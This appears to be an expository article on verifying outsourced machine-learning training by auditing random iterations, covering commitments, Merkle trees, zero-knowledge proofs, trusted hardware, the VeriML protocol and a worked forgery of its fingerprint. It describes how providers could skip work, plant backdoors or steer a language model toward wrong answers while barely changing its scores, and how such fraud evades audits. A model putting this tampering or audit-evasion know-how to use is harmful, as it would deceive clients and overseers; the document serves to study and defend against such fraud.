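# Checking outsourced machine-learning training by auditing randomly chosen iterations

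## Outsourced training and the tools for checking it

In outsourced training, a client pays a provider to train a machine-learning model on the provider's machines. Clients do this because the hardware is expensive and hard to run, or because the model they want to adapt is proprietary and its owner will not release the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Either way, the client cannot see the computation. Auditing methods aim to give the client evidence that the provider followed the agreed procedure, using far less computation than repeating the training would take.

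A provider could run 1,000 training iterations, deliver the finished model and bill the client for 10,000. *VeriML* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2019) uses this case to show how little evidence the client has, since both the short run and the long one produce weights with the right dimensions. The client cannot work out the proper bill in advance, because the number of iterations a model needs before it stops improving depends on the data, the settings and chance. With proprietary language models, the client often does not receive the weights at all, because the provider keeps them and sells access through an interface. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a visibility gap.

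### One iteration, worked by hand

Most neural networks learn by some form of stochastic gradient descent. Each iteration takes the current weights and a small batch of examples, measures how far the model's predictions miss, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. For linear regression, the simplest case, the rule is

w′ = w − (α/b) · Σ (xᵢ·w − yᵢ) xᵢ

where w stands for the weights, b for the number of examples in the batch, xᵢ for the inputs of example i, yᵢ for its correct answer and α for the learning rate, which sets the size of the shift.

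Suppose the model has two weights, currently (1, 0), and the learning rate is 0.1. The batch holds two examples: inputs (1, 2) with correct answer 3, and inputs (3, 1) with correct answer 5. The model predicts 1 and 3, so it falls short by 2 both times. Multiplying each error of −2 by the inputs gives (−2, −4) and (−6, −2), which average to (−4, −3). The iteration subtracts a tenth of that average from the weights, making them (1.4, 0.3). The model now predicts 2.0 and 4.5 on the same examples, closer to the correct answers than before.

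If the provider skips the second example to save half the work, the average becomes (−2, −4) and the new weights become (1.2, 0.4). Nobody can tell that these weights are wrong without knowing the starting weights and the batch and redoing the calculation.

Each iteration starts from the result of the previous one. Suppose both runs receive a second batch of two examples, inputs (1, 0) with answer 2 and inputs (0, 1) with answer 1. The honest run moves to (1.43, 0.335) and the shortened one to (1.24, 0.43), even though the provider computed this second step correctly in both. An honest provider must compute the first 9,999 iterations to reach iteration 10,000, but anyone who has the correct input to iteration 5,000 can check that iteration alone.

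For a real model, that input includes more than the weights. Common optimizers such as AdamW keep running averages of past gradients for every weight, and data shuffling and some operations inside the network use random numbers. The state, meaning everything needed to continue training, therefore consists of the weights, the optimizer values, the random-number state and the position in the data. A checkpoint is a state that the provider saves during the run so that someone can reconstruct later iterations from it.

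### How a provider can deviate

The most obvious way for a provider to cheat is to do less training than the client paid for. Jin and colleagues describe a client who pays for three passes over 100,000 samples and gets one pass over 50,000, which is a sixth of the work but yields a model good enough to pass rough checks. The provider might also start from a smaller or weaker model than the contract specifies. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested subtler shortcuts in *OVIG*: processing only nine of the ten slices in a batch, reusing a gradient from an earlier iteration, or computing in 16-bit precision and storing the result as if it were 32-bit.

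A trainer may also cheat for reasons other than saving money. A company may have promised differential privacy, a method that adds random noise in every iteration so that the model reveals little about any one person in the data. The noise lowers accuracy, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that secretly leaves it out to get a better model. Others may want the model to misbehave. In another of Jin and colleagues' examples, a malicious employee adds poisoned data to the training set and deletes it afterwards, and the model then works normally until its input contains a particular phrase.

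Testing the finished model catches some of this, but average scores can miss errors on a few samples. Su and colleagues trained an image classifier and a language model for 10,000 iterations each. For each of ten chosen samples, they steered the updates in a hundred iterations towards a wrong answer. Both models then got all ten samples wrong. The image classifier's accuracy fell from 93.14 to 93.06 per cent, and the language model's accuracy in predicting the next token rose by 0.024 percentage points.

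For an auditor, the number of iterations a deviation touches matters more than how it works. Work-skipping means deviating in many iterations to save computation. It pays only in bulk, since leaving out one iteration in 10,000 saves a hundredth of one per cent of the cost. Targeted tampering means changing one or a few iterations to alter the model's behaviour, and here a small number may be enough. (The company that leaves out the privacy noise saves little computation, but if it does so throughout the run it is as exposed to random checks as a work-skipper.)

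Ge and colleagues make a similar distinction by frequency alone, between dense and sparse deviations, and argue that an audit can tolerate the sparse ones. They set the boundary at 50 iterations, which was at most 1 per cent of the run in their image and language experiments. In the attacks they tried, the noise stayed in place and the provider submitted forged gradients that pulled the model towards one trained without privacy protection. With 50 such iterations, the model improved by less than one point on every task but one, where it gained about 2.3 points. This is reassuring about a provider who wants a generally better model, but not about one who wants a particular wrong answer. Su and colleagues needed only 1 per cent of the iterations per target, with no check limiting the size of the changes.

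### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

Checking an iteration after the fact requires a record of the run that the provider can no longer edit. The basic tool is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value, 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same input always gives the same output, but changing one digit of one weight gives a completely different output. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output, so a provider who has sent the hash of a state cannot later pass off another state as the original.

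A hash used like this is a simple commitment, a short value that lets the data's owner reveal the data later but not change it. *Certified but Private* (2026) gives the two properties that cryptographers want. A commitment is binding if its maker cannot find different data that matches it, and hiding if it reveals nothing about the data. A hash of the data alone is binding but not fully hiding, because anyone who guesses the data can hash the guess and compare. Mixing a secret random number into the input prevents others from checking guesses this way.

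A Merkle tree lets the provider send one hash instead of 10,000. The provider hashes every state, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single value, the root, remains. The client stores only the root, which takes 32 bytes. To open state 5,000 later, the provider sends that state and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. The client recomputes the path upwards and compares the result with the root. For 10,000 states the path has 14 hashes, less than half a kilobyte, however large the states are. Su and colleagues commit to training states in this way, with each state including both weights and optimizer values.

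A provider can commit to 10,000 invented states as easily as to real ones, so the commitment does not show that the record is true. The client still needs a way to check that one state leads to the next.

### Circuits and proofs

The straightforward way to check an iteration is to replay it by running the training step again from the committed state and comparing the results. To do this, the client needs suitable hardware and access to the weights. With a proof system the client needs neither, but the provider has to do considerable extra computation.

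Proof systems calculate in a finite field, typically the whole numbers from zero to just below some large prime, with arithmetic that wraps around at that prime. With the prime 7, for instance, 5 + 4 is 2 and 5 × 4 is 6. Every result is exact, without the rounding of ordinary computer arithmetic. But the field has no decimals, so a weight of 1.4 has to become a whole number, such as 14 with an agreed scale of ten.

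The provider or client then writes the computation as a circuit, a fixed list of additions and multiplications over the field. Each multiplication of two variables becomes a constraint, an equation that the values must satisfy. The first hand-worked iteration above contains eight such multiplications, four for the predictions and four to multiply errors by inputs. Additions, and multiplications by a fixed number such as the learning rate, add little overhead in the encoding that Zhao and colleagues use. The witness is the set of private values in the circuit, here the weights and every intermediate result.

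A SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is a short proof that the prover knows a witness satisfying all the constraints. In this setting, the prover is the provider and the verifier is usually the client. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets out what such a proof should achieve. Completeness means that an honest prover can always convince the verifier. Soundness means that a dishonest prover with realistic computing power succeeds only with negligible probability. Succinctness means that the size of the proof and the time to check it grow more slowly than the computation itself.

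A proof can also be zero-knowledge, meaning that it reveals nothing about the witness beyond the truth of the claim. Outsourced training needs this property because a client who saw the weights during the audit could take the model without paying. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that blockchain developers often call a system "zero-knowledge" when it relies only on short proofs and hides nothing.

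A valid proof covers only what the circuit encodes. If no constraint ties the batch to the client's dataset, a provider can train on other data and still produce a valid proof.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) relies on a processor feature instead of mathematics. The feature isolates a program from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. It can also issue a signed statement of which program produced a given output, which is called remote attestation. The client checks the signature and trusts the chip to isolate the program and identify it correctly.

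Speed depends on which processor contains the TEE. Ge and colleagues found that training language models entirely inside a conventional processor's TEE took about eight to nine times as long as ordinary training on graphics processors (GPUs). Some recent GPUs have their own TEEs, though many GPUs still in use do not. Allen and colleagues cite an overhead below 7 per cent for running, but not training, a language model with 8 billion parameters in a GPU's TEE.

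Current server TEEs defend against hostile software, but their designers gave up some resistance to physical attack in exchange for speed. A provider who owns the building has the physical access needed for such an attack.

### Why not prove the whole run

In principle the provider could put all 10,000 iterations into one circuit and hand over a single proof, but proving is much slower than training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives figures for low-rank fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one iteration takes two to four minutes on a data-centre GPU, about a thousand times as long as the iteration itself. At this rate, proving 10,000 iterations would take two to four weeks, for a job that trains in 20 to 40 minutes.

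Part of the overhead comes from the arithmetic. AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but many proof systems use field elements about 256 bits wide, and multiplying two of them takes many smaller operations. The other large source of overhead is the witness, which includes every intermediate value and every gradient. The prover must commit to this data and move it in and out of memory. For one fine-tuning iteration of a 7-billion-parameter model, Xia and colleagues put the total memory allocation at about 2.9 terabytes, which fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover processes one layer at a time.

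A single circuit for the whole training run would need a separate copy of the same operations for every iteration, because circuits have no loops. At 2.9 terabytes per copy, 10,000 iterations would take about 29 petabytes. Someone would also have to fix the number of copies before training, when nobody knows how many iterations the model will need. Systems that prove every iteration avoid using a single circuit by proving iterations separately and merging the proofs, but they still have to do the work of proving each one.

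The client can instead check a sample of iterations. The provider trains as usual, records a fingerprint (a short value standing for one state) after every iteration, and at the end sends the client a commitment to the whole record. The client then draws a few iterations at random, which is called the challenge. For each one, the provider must show, by a proof or by opening the states for replay, that the recorded state before it and the agreed batch lead to the recorded state after it. The draw must come after the commitment, because a provider who knew it beforehand could run those iterations and skip the rest. Jin and colleagues trace the idea to a 1999 scheme for auditing remote computers, and Zhao and colleagues combined it with SNARKs for machine-learning training in VeriML. How well it works depends on the corrupted fraction, the share of iterations that would fail if checked. If 9,000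 of 10,000 iterations never took place, a single random draw has a 90% chance of landing on a missing one. The chance of detection falls to 1 in 10,000 if the provider has altered just one iteration.

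## What counts as correctly performed training

The client and the provider need an exact definition of a correct run to determine which iterations would fail a check. Checking iterations one by one is not enough to show that a run is correct, because a provider can compute every iteration correctly and still deliver a model that the client did not order.

### The conditions

Suppose the provider's record lists a start state and an end state for each of N iterations. Let F be the agreed training rule, which turns a state and a batch into the next state. The provider trained correctly if all of the following hold:

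1. The first start state is the agreed initial state.
2. In every iteration, applying F to the start state and the agreed batch gives the end state.
3. The end state of each iteration is the start state of the next.
4. The weights in the last end state are those of the delivered model.
5. The two parties fixed F, the order of the data, all random numbers and the stopping point before training began.

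A provider who could choose the batches during training could use some examples three times and omit others while still following F in every iteration. To prevent this, the client in OVIG publishes a complete task before training starts, specifying the initial model, dataset, optimizer, loss function, batch size, number of iterations, random seeds, data order, learning-rate schedule and number precision. Su and colleagues publish only Merkle roots for the model and dataset, because both are too large to post in full. Anyone can then work out the batch and learning rate for iteration 5,000 before the provider runs it. The later audit uses randomness only to choose which iterations to check.

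In VeriML, the client draws the seed that selects the batches. A fresh seed also prevents the provider from reselling the record of an earlier run of the same job, because the batches no longer match.

Researchers rarely know the right settings before trying a few, so fixing everything in advance is awkward. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) lets a scientist experiment freely and then post a blueprint, a full specification of one run, before starting the run that others will verify. A public ledger keeps every posted blueprint with its verdict, but not the experiments that led to it. A verified run may therefore be the best of many attempts, and readers can't tell from the ledger how many there were.

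Even two honest providers with the same task will not get identical numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 from left to right, but 101 if the two small numbers go first. Different GPUs add in different orders. Su and colleagues therefore define correctness as membership in a set of honest trajectories,

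H(T) = {τ : τ follows T on supported hardware}

where T is the published task and τ is a run. Two honest runs may differ in their last digits and both belong to the set.

Nguyen and colleagues also leave the random initial weights open, which makes the set of valid final models much larger. Two scientists who follow the same blueprint end up with different but equally valid models, so comparing their final weights doesn't show whether either trained correctly. But anyone with a recorded start state and list of batches can reproduce the next 50 iterations up to rounding, so a short stretch of training can still be checked.

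### Tying the iterations together

In the hand-worked example, the provider could start from weights (0, 0) instead of the agreed (1, 0). Applying the rule correctly to the first batch would then give (0.9, 0.55), and the provider could compute every later iteration correctly too, so no check of a single iteration would reveal the wrong starting weights. In a real job, those weights might come from a weaker base model or one that already contains a backdoor.

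The same trick works in the middle of a run if nobody checks an iteration's starting state against the record. Zhao and colleagues describe a provider who uses an all-zero state for a challenged iteration. In linear regression, every prediction is then zero, so the provider skips computing predictions and only updates the weights.

Su and colleagues close both gaps by how they structure the record. The provider saves a state at regular intervals, for instance every 2,000 iterations, and commits to the saved states as one ordered list. The end of one interval and the start of the next are the same entry in that list, so the provider cannot submit two different states for the same point. The trainable weights in the first entry must match the published initial model, and those in the last entry must match the delivered model. Weights that the task does not train must be the same in both models.

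These anchors cover the weights but not the optimizer values, and Su and colleagues exclude attacks on those values from their scope. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, have the provider commit to the complete initial state, including the optimizer's iteration counter and its place in the learning-rate schedule. They also changed either the optimizer's running averages or the position in the data in copies of an honest record and recomputed the commitment to match, and their verifier rejected both kinds of altered record.

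In SciCheck, a scientist commits to segments of 50 iterations, each with its own start and end, and a verifier repeats ten of these segments. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the protocol doesn't require the segments to form one continuous run that ends at the submitted model. A scientist could train once honestly, commit to the segments from that run and submit a different model. This saves no computation, but it would let them deliver a model with a backdoor. To prevent this, Nguyen and colleagues suggest comparing the hash of each segment's end with the hash of the next segment's start, and the hash of the last segment's end with the hash of the submitted model.

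Such comparisons take little computation and are exact, because they use only values that the provider has already recorded. Nobody recomputes anything, so rounding can't affect the result. An audit can therefore check the initial state, every link between iterations and the delivered model for the whole run. It needs sampling only to test whether the provider followed the training rule.

Each of these ties prevents a particular fraud. Xia and colleagues removed some of them one at a time from a small test system. Without the tie to the agreed specification, a provider could swap the base model unnoticed. Without the tie to the batch, it could use data from outside the committed dataset. Without the tie to the checkpoints, it could forge the last one.

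### Counting the violations

In the hand-worked example, the provider who skipped half of the first batch ended up with wrong weights. A check of the second iteration still passes, because applying the rule to (1.2, 0.4) gives (1.24, 0.43). Later iterations carry the error forward but add no new violation.

The number of iterations that would fail depends on how the verifier checks them, so Xia and colleagues define the set of violations relative to the verifier's procedure. They tested a 20-iteration record with checkpoints every five iterations, in which the provider had made up the result of iteration 7. A verifier who checks each iteration from its own recorded start state would reject only iteration 7. A verifier who replays from the last checkpoint starts at state 5, so challenges to iterations 7 through 10 all replay iteration 7 and fail. A challenge to iteration 11 starts from the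 corrupted checkpoint at 10 and passes. In their test, the version that replayed the whole interval rejected forged evidence for iterations 8 and 10, which an earlier version without that replay had accepted.

In this record the provider computed one iteration falsely, four challenges would expose it, and 14 states differ from those of an honest run. The corrupted fraction is 5 per cent for the first kind of check and 20 per cent for the second. A comparison with an honest run would wrongly suggest 70 per cent, and anyone who planned an audit using that figure would draw far too few samples.

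A check can also test for less than the agreement requires, so a run outside H(T) can still pass. Su and colleagues compare gradients in their replay test and allow for rounding differences. They therefore aim to catch only what they call gradient-visible deviations, which change the gradients by more than hardware does when training is performed honestly.

### Correct runs that the client may not want

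If the agreed dataset already contains poisoned examples when the client commits to it, a provider who trains on it as agreed meets every condition, but the model may still have a backdoor. Xia and colleagues put this case out of scope and use it in their simulations as a negative control, a case the audit is not meant to catch.

The same examples would be a violation if the provider had added them after the agreement. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with small networks by corrupting 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the training examples, mostly by flipping labels. Their verifier repeated segments of the training with the blueprint's data and rejected every such run. Sampling detects this kind of corruption easily, because even at 10 per cent a batch of 128 examples contains about 13 corrupted ones, so practically every iteration is wrong. If the data was harmful from the start, the commitment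 helps only in a later investigation, because nobody can replace the dataset unnoticed before then.

Billing raises a similar problem. In VeriML, the provider should stop when accuracy improves by less than an agreed threshold from one pass over the data to the next. A provider who charges by the iteration may continue past that point, and because every extra iteration will be correct, the client can detect the overrun only by checking the stopping rule. That would require proof of the model's accuracy after several passes, which Zhao and colleagues consider too computationally demanding. The problem doesn't arise when the number of iterations is fixed, as in OVIG.

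The paper suggests a bonus for finishing by a given time instead, and argues that the provider gains little from overtraining because the extra iterations require computation. That argument is weak when the client pays per iteration, because a provider that profits from the first 10,000 iterations will usually profit from the next 10,000 too.

### Process and outcome

Everything so far concerns how the provider arrived at the weights. A client could instead test what the finished model does, but good performance does not show that the provider trained the model correctly. A provider can also follow the instructions perfectly and return a useless model, for example if the client chose a learning rate that is far too high.

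Su and colleagues steered two models towards ten wrong answers each, and their results show how little an average score may reveal. In each attacked iteration, the provider computed the normal gradient and a second one from a batch in which the chosen sample carried a wrong answer, then added a multiple of the second to the first. The image classifier, a ResNet-152, lost only 0.08 percentage points of top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which its first guess is right. That is eight images on the usual 10,000-image test set for CIFAR-10, the collection they used. Its top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right label is among its first five guesses, stayed at 99.790 per cent, and its loss rose from 0.203 to 0.204.

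In the language model, Qwen3-4B, top-5 accuracy changed by 0.004 percentage points, and the share of sequences it reproduced exactly fell by half a percentage point to 4 per cent. A client would have no reason to suspect anything from these figures. A process audit would be much more likely to detect the attack. With a hundred attacked iterations per target, close to 1,000 of the 10,000 iterations were false, so about one random challenge in ten would land on one of them.

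Xia and colleagues note that a passed process audit doesn't show how much computation the provider used or how good the final model is.

### Proving a score instead of a run

An outcome test at least takes little compute, and a proof system can let the client trust the result without ever seeing the weights. zkLLMPoT (Liang and colleagues, October 2026) takes this approach. Although its full title includes the words "proof of training", it proves a finished language model's score on chosen text.

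The auditor, who may be the client or a regulator, first sets the measure and the range of acceptable scores. The provider turns the model's architecture and the measure into a circuit and commits to the weights. The auditor then chooses the test sequences. The provider runs the model on them, reports the score and proves that the committed weights produce it. The order matters, as it does in an audit of iterations, because a provider who knew the sequences beforehand could train the model on them.

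The standard measure is the next-token loss,

v = −Σ log p(xᵢ₊₁ | x₁, …, xᵢ)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and one at 0.5 adds about 0.69, so lower is better. The auditor can choose other measures, such as the difference in loss between two groups of texts as a test of fairness. The loss on a single document gives a hint about the process, since an unusually low value suggests that the model saw the document in training.

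Liang and colleagues report that, for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and a sequence of 512 tokens, producing the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds on a data-centre GPU and checking it takes less than half a second. The proof is 17 to 20 megabytes. Committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds, but the provider does this only once per model. For a model with 13 billion parameters, producing the proof takes 131 seconds. These times and the proof size don't grow with the number of training iterations, because the proof covers a single pass through the finished model.

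These proving times are sums of separate benchmarks for each type of operation in the model, rather than timings of a complete proof. The operations are matrix multiplications, normalization of values between layers, activation functions and the softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions. The softmax accounts for 56 to 64 per cent of the total. The benchmarks used synthetic numbers in arrays of the right size instead of trained models' weights. To compare model sizes, Liang and colleagues measured the matrix multiplications directly and interpolated the proving times for the other operations. The circuit uses a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, so the proof establishes the score of that rounded copy.

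The proof doesn't cover the backward pass, which computes the gradients, or the optimizer. It therefore gives no evidence about which data the provider used or how many iterations took place, if any. A provider could pass with a suitable model downloaded from the internet. The manipulated Qwen3-4B, whose top-1 accuracy was slightly higher than the honest model's, could also pass unless the auditor happened to choose one of the ten targeted samples.

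A score can distinguish a model that has had some training on a subject from one that has had none. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work in which further training on biomedical text lowered the loss on unseen biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99, a gap far larger than the rounding error in their circuit. Distinguishing 1,000 iterations of training from 10,000 is harder, because the client would have to know in advance what loss each should produce. The acceptable range already has to be calibrated for every new task.

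Zhao and colleagues propose a similar accuracy proof as an optional addition to their audit of iterations, for clients who do not trust the provider to deliver the model that passed the audit. A client who receives both kinds of evidence for the same committed weights learns how the provider produced the model and how well it performs.

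## Committing to the run before the audit: the VeriML protocol

The client has to wait until training ends to choose which iterations to check, because a provider who knew the choice in advance could run only those. Even then, a provider asked for iteration 10,000 can take any weights, apply the training rule once to the agreed batch, and give a valid proof that it applied the rule correctly. That proof would not show that the provider ran the previous 9,999 iterations.

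Zhao and colleagues designed VeriML to rule out both tricks. Before the client chooses which iterations to audit, the provider hands over a record with an entry for every iteration. Each later proof must match the entries before and after the iteration it covers. The preprint appeared in 2019, and they published a journal version covering the same six learning algorithms in 2021. The details below, including the security proof, come from the preprint.

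Researchers had already met this problem when they outsourced work to strangers' computers. *Distributed Execution with Remote Audit* (Monrose, Wyckoff and Rubin, 1999) describes a scheme for Java programs in which a worker saves the program's state at many points and sends the whole sequence to a verifier. The verifier picks a few states at random, runs the program from each to the next, and compares the result with the saved state. *Uncheatable grid computing* (Du, Jia and colleagues, 2004) considers jobs that apply one function to a long list of inputs. The worker commits to all the results in a Merkle tree before the supervisor draws a sample. Those results do not depend on one another, so the supervisor can recompute any of them from its input alone. In training, each iteration starts from the previous iteration's output, so the record must also connect each iteration to the one before.

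### What VeriML assumes about the two parties

The provider in VeriML is "malicious but rational", which means it will break any rule, but only for money. The expected fraud is skipping work. Monrose and colleagues made the same distinction, calling a worker "cheating" if it tries to spend less computing time than the job needs and "malicious" if it wants to spoil the result even at extra cost. They tried to catch only cheating workers. A random check in either system can still catch sabotage, but neither system is designed for a provider who would pay to commit it.

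The client follows the protocol but may try to learn the model's weights before paying for them, so VeriML uses zero-knowledge proofs. VeriML does not hide the client's data from the provider, which trains on it unencrypted.

### From the seed to the proof

The two parties first agree on the learning rate, the batch size and the stopping rule. The client writes one iteration as a circuit and generates a pair of keys for it, one for making proofs and one for checking them. It also sends the provider the random seed that selects the batches.

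The provider then trains the model, computing and storing a fingerprint of the new state after every iteration. Each fingerprint takes 32 bytes, so a run of 10,000 iterations produces a list of about 320 kilobytes. At the end the provider sends the client the whole list, which serves as the commitment.

Keeping every state as well would take far more space, so the provider saves a checkpoint only at regular intervals, for example every 50 iterations. The provider keeps these checkpoints private. They contain just the weights, because VeriML trains with plain gradient descent.

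The client draws the iterations to check only after the provider has committed to the run. It sends their numbers to the provider, together with the circuit and the proving key, and the provider confirms that the circuit describes the agreed training rule. If the client draws iteration 5,020, for example, the provider needs the weights after iteration 5,019. If its nearest checkpoint is from iteration 5,001, it reruns 18 iterations to recover them. This step involves no cryptography and takes no more computation than ordinary training.

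The rerun must reproduce the original weights exactly, since a difference in the last digit would change the fingerprint completely. VeriML can rely on exact reproduction because it calculates with whole numbers. Ordinary training on GPUs doesn't guarantee it, because rounding can differ between runs.

The provider then proves that it knows weights matching fingerprint 5,019 and that one correct iteration on batch 5,020 turns them into weights matching fingerprint 5,020. The client works out the batch from the seed, checks the proof against that batch, and compares both fingerprints with the list it received earlier. It accepts the run only if every sampled iteration passes. The number of iterations it should sample depends on the fraction of corrupted iterations it wants to detect.

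A provider can no longer answer with an iteration computed from arbitrary weights, because those weights would have to match an entry it committed to before the draw. The client also has to ensure that no two batches are the same. Zhao and colleagues warn that repeated batches would make fingerprints easier to forge. Monrose and colleagues had a similar worry about loops, in which a worker could substitute the record of one pass for that of another, so they required every stretch of the program to leave a trace that depends on what came before.

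Decision trees need a different record because they grow by splitting the data into smaller groups instead of updating weights in iterations. The client first sorts the values of each feature into ranges and counts them. The provider records a fingerprint of these counts for each node of the tree, and the client samples nodes instead of iterations. For each sampled node, the proof shows that the counts in its branches add up to the node's own counts. The list of fingerprints would reveal the tree's shape, so the provider adds dummy nodes until all branches have the same length.

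### The fingerprint and the gap between iterations

The proof has to cover the calculation of the fingerprint. The obvious choice, a SHA-256 hash of all the weights, would take many constraints because SHA-256 shifts and mixes individual bits, while the proof's circuit is made for addition and multiplication. The number of constraints also grows with the number of weights in the model.

Zhao and colleagues reduce the weights to a single number first and hash only that. A plain sum would be too crude, since an error of +1 in one weight and −1 in another would cancel out. They therefore multiply each weight by its own random coefficient before adding. With v for the list of coefficients and w for the weights, the fingerprint is a hash of

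v·w = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + v_d w_d

where d is the number of weights. The client generates v. Multiplying by known coefficients adds little to the circuit, and the hash has the same cost for a large model as for a small one.

The provider also mixes a random number into the hash to hide the sum, but in the preprint this number comes from a "common" seed. If the client has that seed, it can still test guesses about the sum.

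Rounding creates another difficulty. Multiplying two numbers with two decimal places gives a result with four, so the provider has to cut the weights back to the agreed length after each iteration. VeriML fingerprints the weights before this cut, but the next iteration starts from the shortened weights.

The second hand-worked iteration in the introduction ended with the weights (1.43, 0.335). Truncating them to two decimal places gives (1.43, 0.33). With coefficients (1, 2), the weighted sum is 2.10 before truncation and 2.09 after it, and the hashes of these two numbers are unrelated. The client therefore cannot compare the next iteration's input directly with the committed fingerprint. But if the client left the input unchecked, the provider could substitute all-zero weights, as described earlier.

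Instead, the provider proves that it knows a number that produces the committed fingerprint and is close to the weighted sum of the input. In the example, each weight loses less than 0.01, so the sum changes by less than 0.01 × (1 + 2) = 0.03. The preprint's limit likewise grows with the number of weights and the size of the coefficients.

This check can accept the wrong weights. For example, the weights (1.45, 0.33) have a weighted sum of 2.11, which is also within 0.03 of 2.10, so they would pass as the input even though they did not come from the previous iteration. Truncating the weights inside the circuit and hashing the result would give an exact match, but the circuit would have to split every weight into bits. In VeriML's encoding, comparing 32-bit numbers by splitting them into bits takes 34 constraints, while a multiplication takes one.

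### Exchanging the model for the money

After a successful audit, the provider still has to send the model's weights and the client still has to pay, and whoever goes first risks getting nothing in return. VeriML handles the exchange with a hash-locked payment, a blockchain transaction that releases money to whoever reveals the input that produces a given hash.

The provider encrypts the final weights with a secret key and sends the client the encrypted file and the hash of the key. The client posts a payment that anyone can collect by publishing a value with that hash. To collect it, the provider must publish the key, which the client reads from the blockchain and uses to decrypt the file. If the provider never publishes the key, the client gets the money back.

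The lock checks only that the published key has the right hash, not what the encrypted file contains. Zero-knowledge contingent payment, the method VeriML builds on, also requires a proof that the key opens the file the buyer wanted. VeriML leaves that proof out because expressing encryption as a circuit takes so many constraints. Zhao and colleagues cite 4.2 million constraints for 300 blocks of AES, a standard cipher. At that rate, even a very small network with about 100,000 weights, which fills 25,408 blocks, would need roughly 356 million constraints.

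The preprint instead assumes that a provider that has trained honestly will also deliver the trained model, since delivering a fake would earn it nothing extra and could damage its reputation. This is reasonable if the provider only wants to save computation, because by then it has already done the work. But a provider that wants the client to use a backdoored model could train correctly, pass the audit, deliver different weights and still collect the fee. For clients who do not accept the assumption, the preprint offers the optional accuracy proof mentioned earlier, tied to a hash of the delivered model.

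The protocol also assumes that both sides will complete it. A provider could take the client's data and disappear. A client could let the provider train and produce proofs, then leave without paying or claim that a valid proof had failed. Deposits held in a contract do not fully solve this, because a client's report of a failed check does not show whether the provider cheated or the client is lying. Having the contract check the proofs could settle the dispute, but Zhao and colleagues consider complex operations on a blockchain too expensive and leave the problem open.

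In VeriML, the client gains little by leaving after it receives the proofs but before it pays, because it wants the weights and the proofs do not contain them. In some other sales, the proof is itself the product. For example, someone who pays for evidence that a storage company still holds a file has that evidence as soon as the proof arrives, and then has no more reason to pay.

However, the client generates the keys for the proof system, and a client who builds them dishonestly can use the resulting proofs to test a guess about a hidden value. When someone sells a Sudoku solution this way, a guess about one cell is right one time in nine. Zhao and colleagues dismiss the risk for models because a weight of l bits has 2ˡ possible values, but this understates the risk, since trained weights are unevenly distributed and many lie close to zero. The preprint also mentions proof systems that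 need no such keys, which would remove the problem.

### Known coefficients make the fingerprint forgeable

The audit depends on each fingerprint identifying only one state. The client chooses the coefficients v, but the provider needs them during training to calculate the fingerprints. According to the preprint's security proof, the provider knows v before committing.

The proof goes on to consider a provider who has obtained some false weights w* without training. They share a fingerprint with the true weights w only if

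v₁(w₁ − w₁*) + v₂(w₂ − w₂*) + … + v_d(w_d − w_d*) = 0

According to the proof, this happens with probability only 2⁻ˡ, where l is the number of bits in each value, because v is uniformly random. That would be correct if the provider had to choose w* before seeing v, but a provider who already knows v can choose w* to satisfy the equation.

The preprint does not discuss this possibility, but an example with two weights shows it. Let v = (1, 2). The states (3, 1) and (1, 2) have the weighted sums 3 + 2 = 5 and 1 + 4 = 5, so they have the same fingerprint. So does every other state (x, y) on the line x + 2y = 5, such as (5, 0).

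For linear regression, a provider can use this freedom to skip the training altogether. Take the first batch from the introduction, with inputs (1, 2) and (3, 1), correct answers 3 and 5, and a learning rate of 0.1. The provider makes up two weighted sums, say 5 before the iteration and 7 after it, and commits to their hashes. If the client challenges this iteration, the provider looks for starting weights that fit both sums. The first sum requires w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Given that, the training rule makes the weighted sum after the iteration 2 + 1.25w₂, which equals 7 when w₂ = 4 and therefore w₁ = −3.

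From (−3, 4), one correct iteration leads to (−1.6, 4.3), whose weighted sum is 7. Every constraint in the circuit holds and both fingerprints match, even though the provider did no training before the challenge. The provider can do the same for every other iteration the client draws, including neighbouring ones, because the client compares only the fingerprints, not the weights.

In practice, a forgery must also use numbers that the fixed-point format can represent. But the provider has only two equations to satisfy and, in the preprint's linear model for house prices, 13 weights to adjust. In a neural network, the second equation is no longer linear, so suitable weights are harder to find, but the preprint doesn't argue that finding them is infeasible. Its proof covers made-up fingerprints and puts the chance of success at 2⁻²ˡ, but it assumes that only one starting state fits the first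 fingerprint.

To guard against this kind of weakness, Monrose and colleagues wanted every stretch of a program to end in a state that a worker could hardly produce without running it. They gave a single yes-or-no result as an example that fails this test, because a worker can guess it correctly half the time. A weighted sum has far more possible values, but a provider who knows the coefficients doesn't need to guess.

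The remedy is for the provider to commit to the complete state after every iteration, for instance with an ordinary hash of all the weights, before the client draws v. The states (3, 1) and (1, 2) now have the same sum only if v₂ is twice v₁. If the client draws both coefficients from the numbers 1 to 100, this is true of 50 of the 10,000 possible pairs, or 0.5%. With 32-bit coefficients, the chance for any two different states is at most about one in four billion, which is the preprint's intended bound.

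Zhao and colleagues do follow this order, by their own account, for a different random vector that they use to check matrix multiplications.

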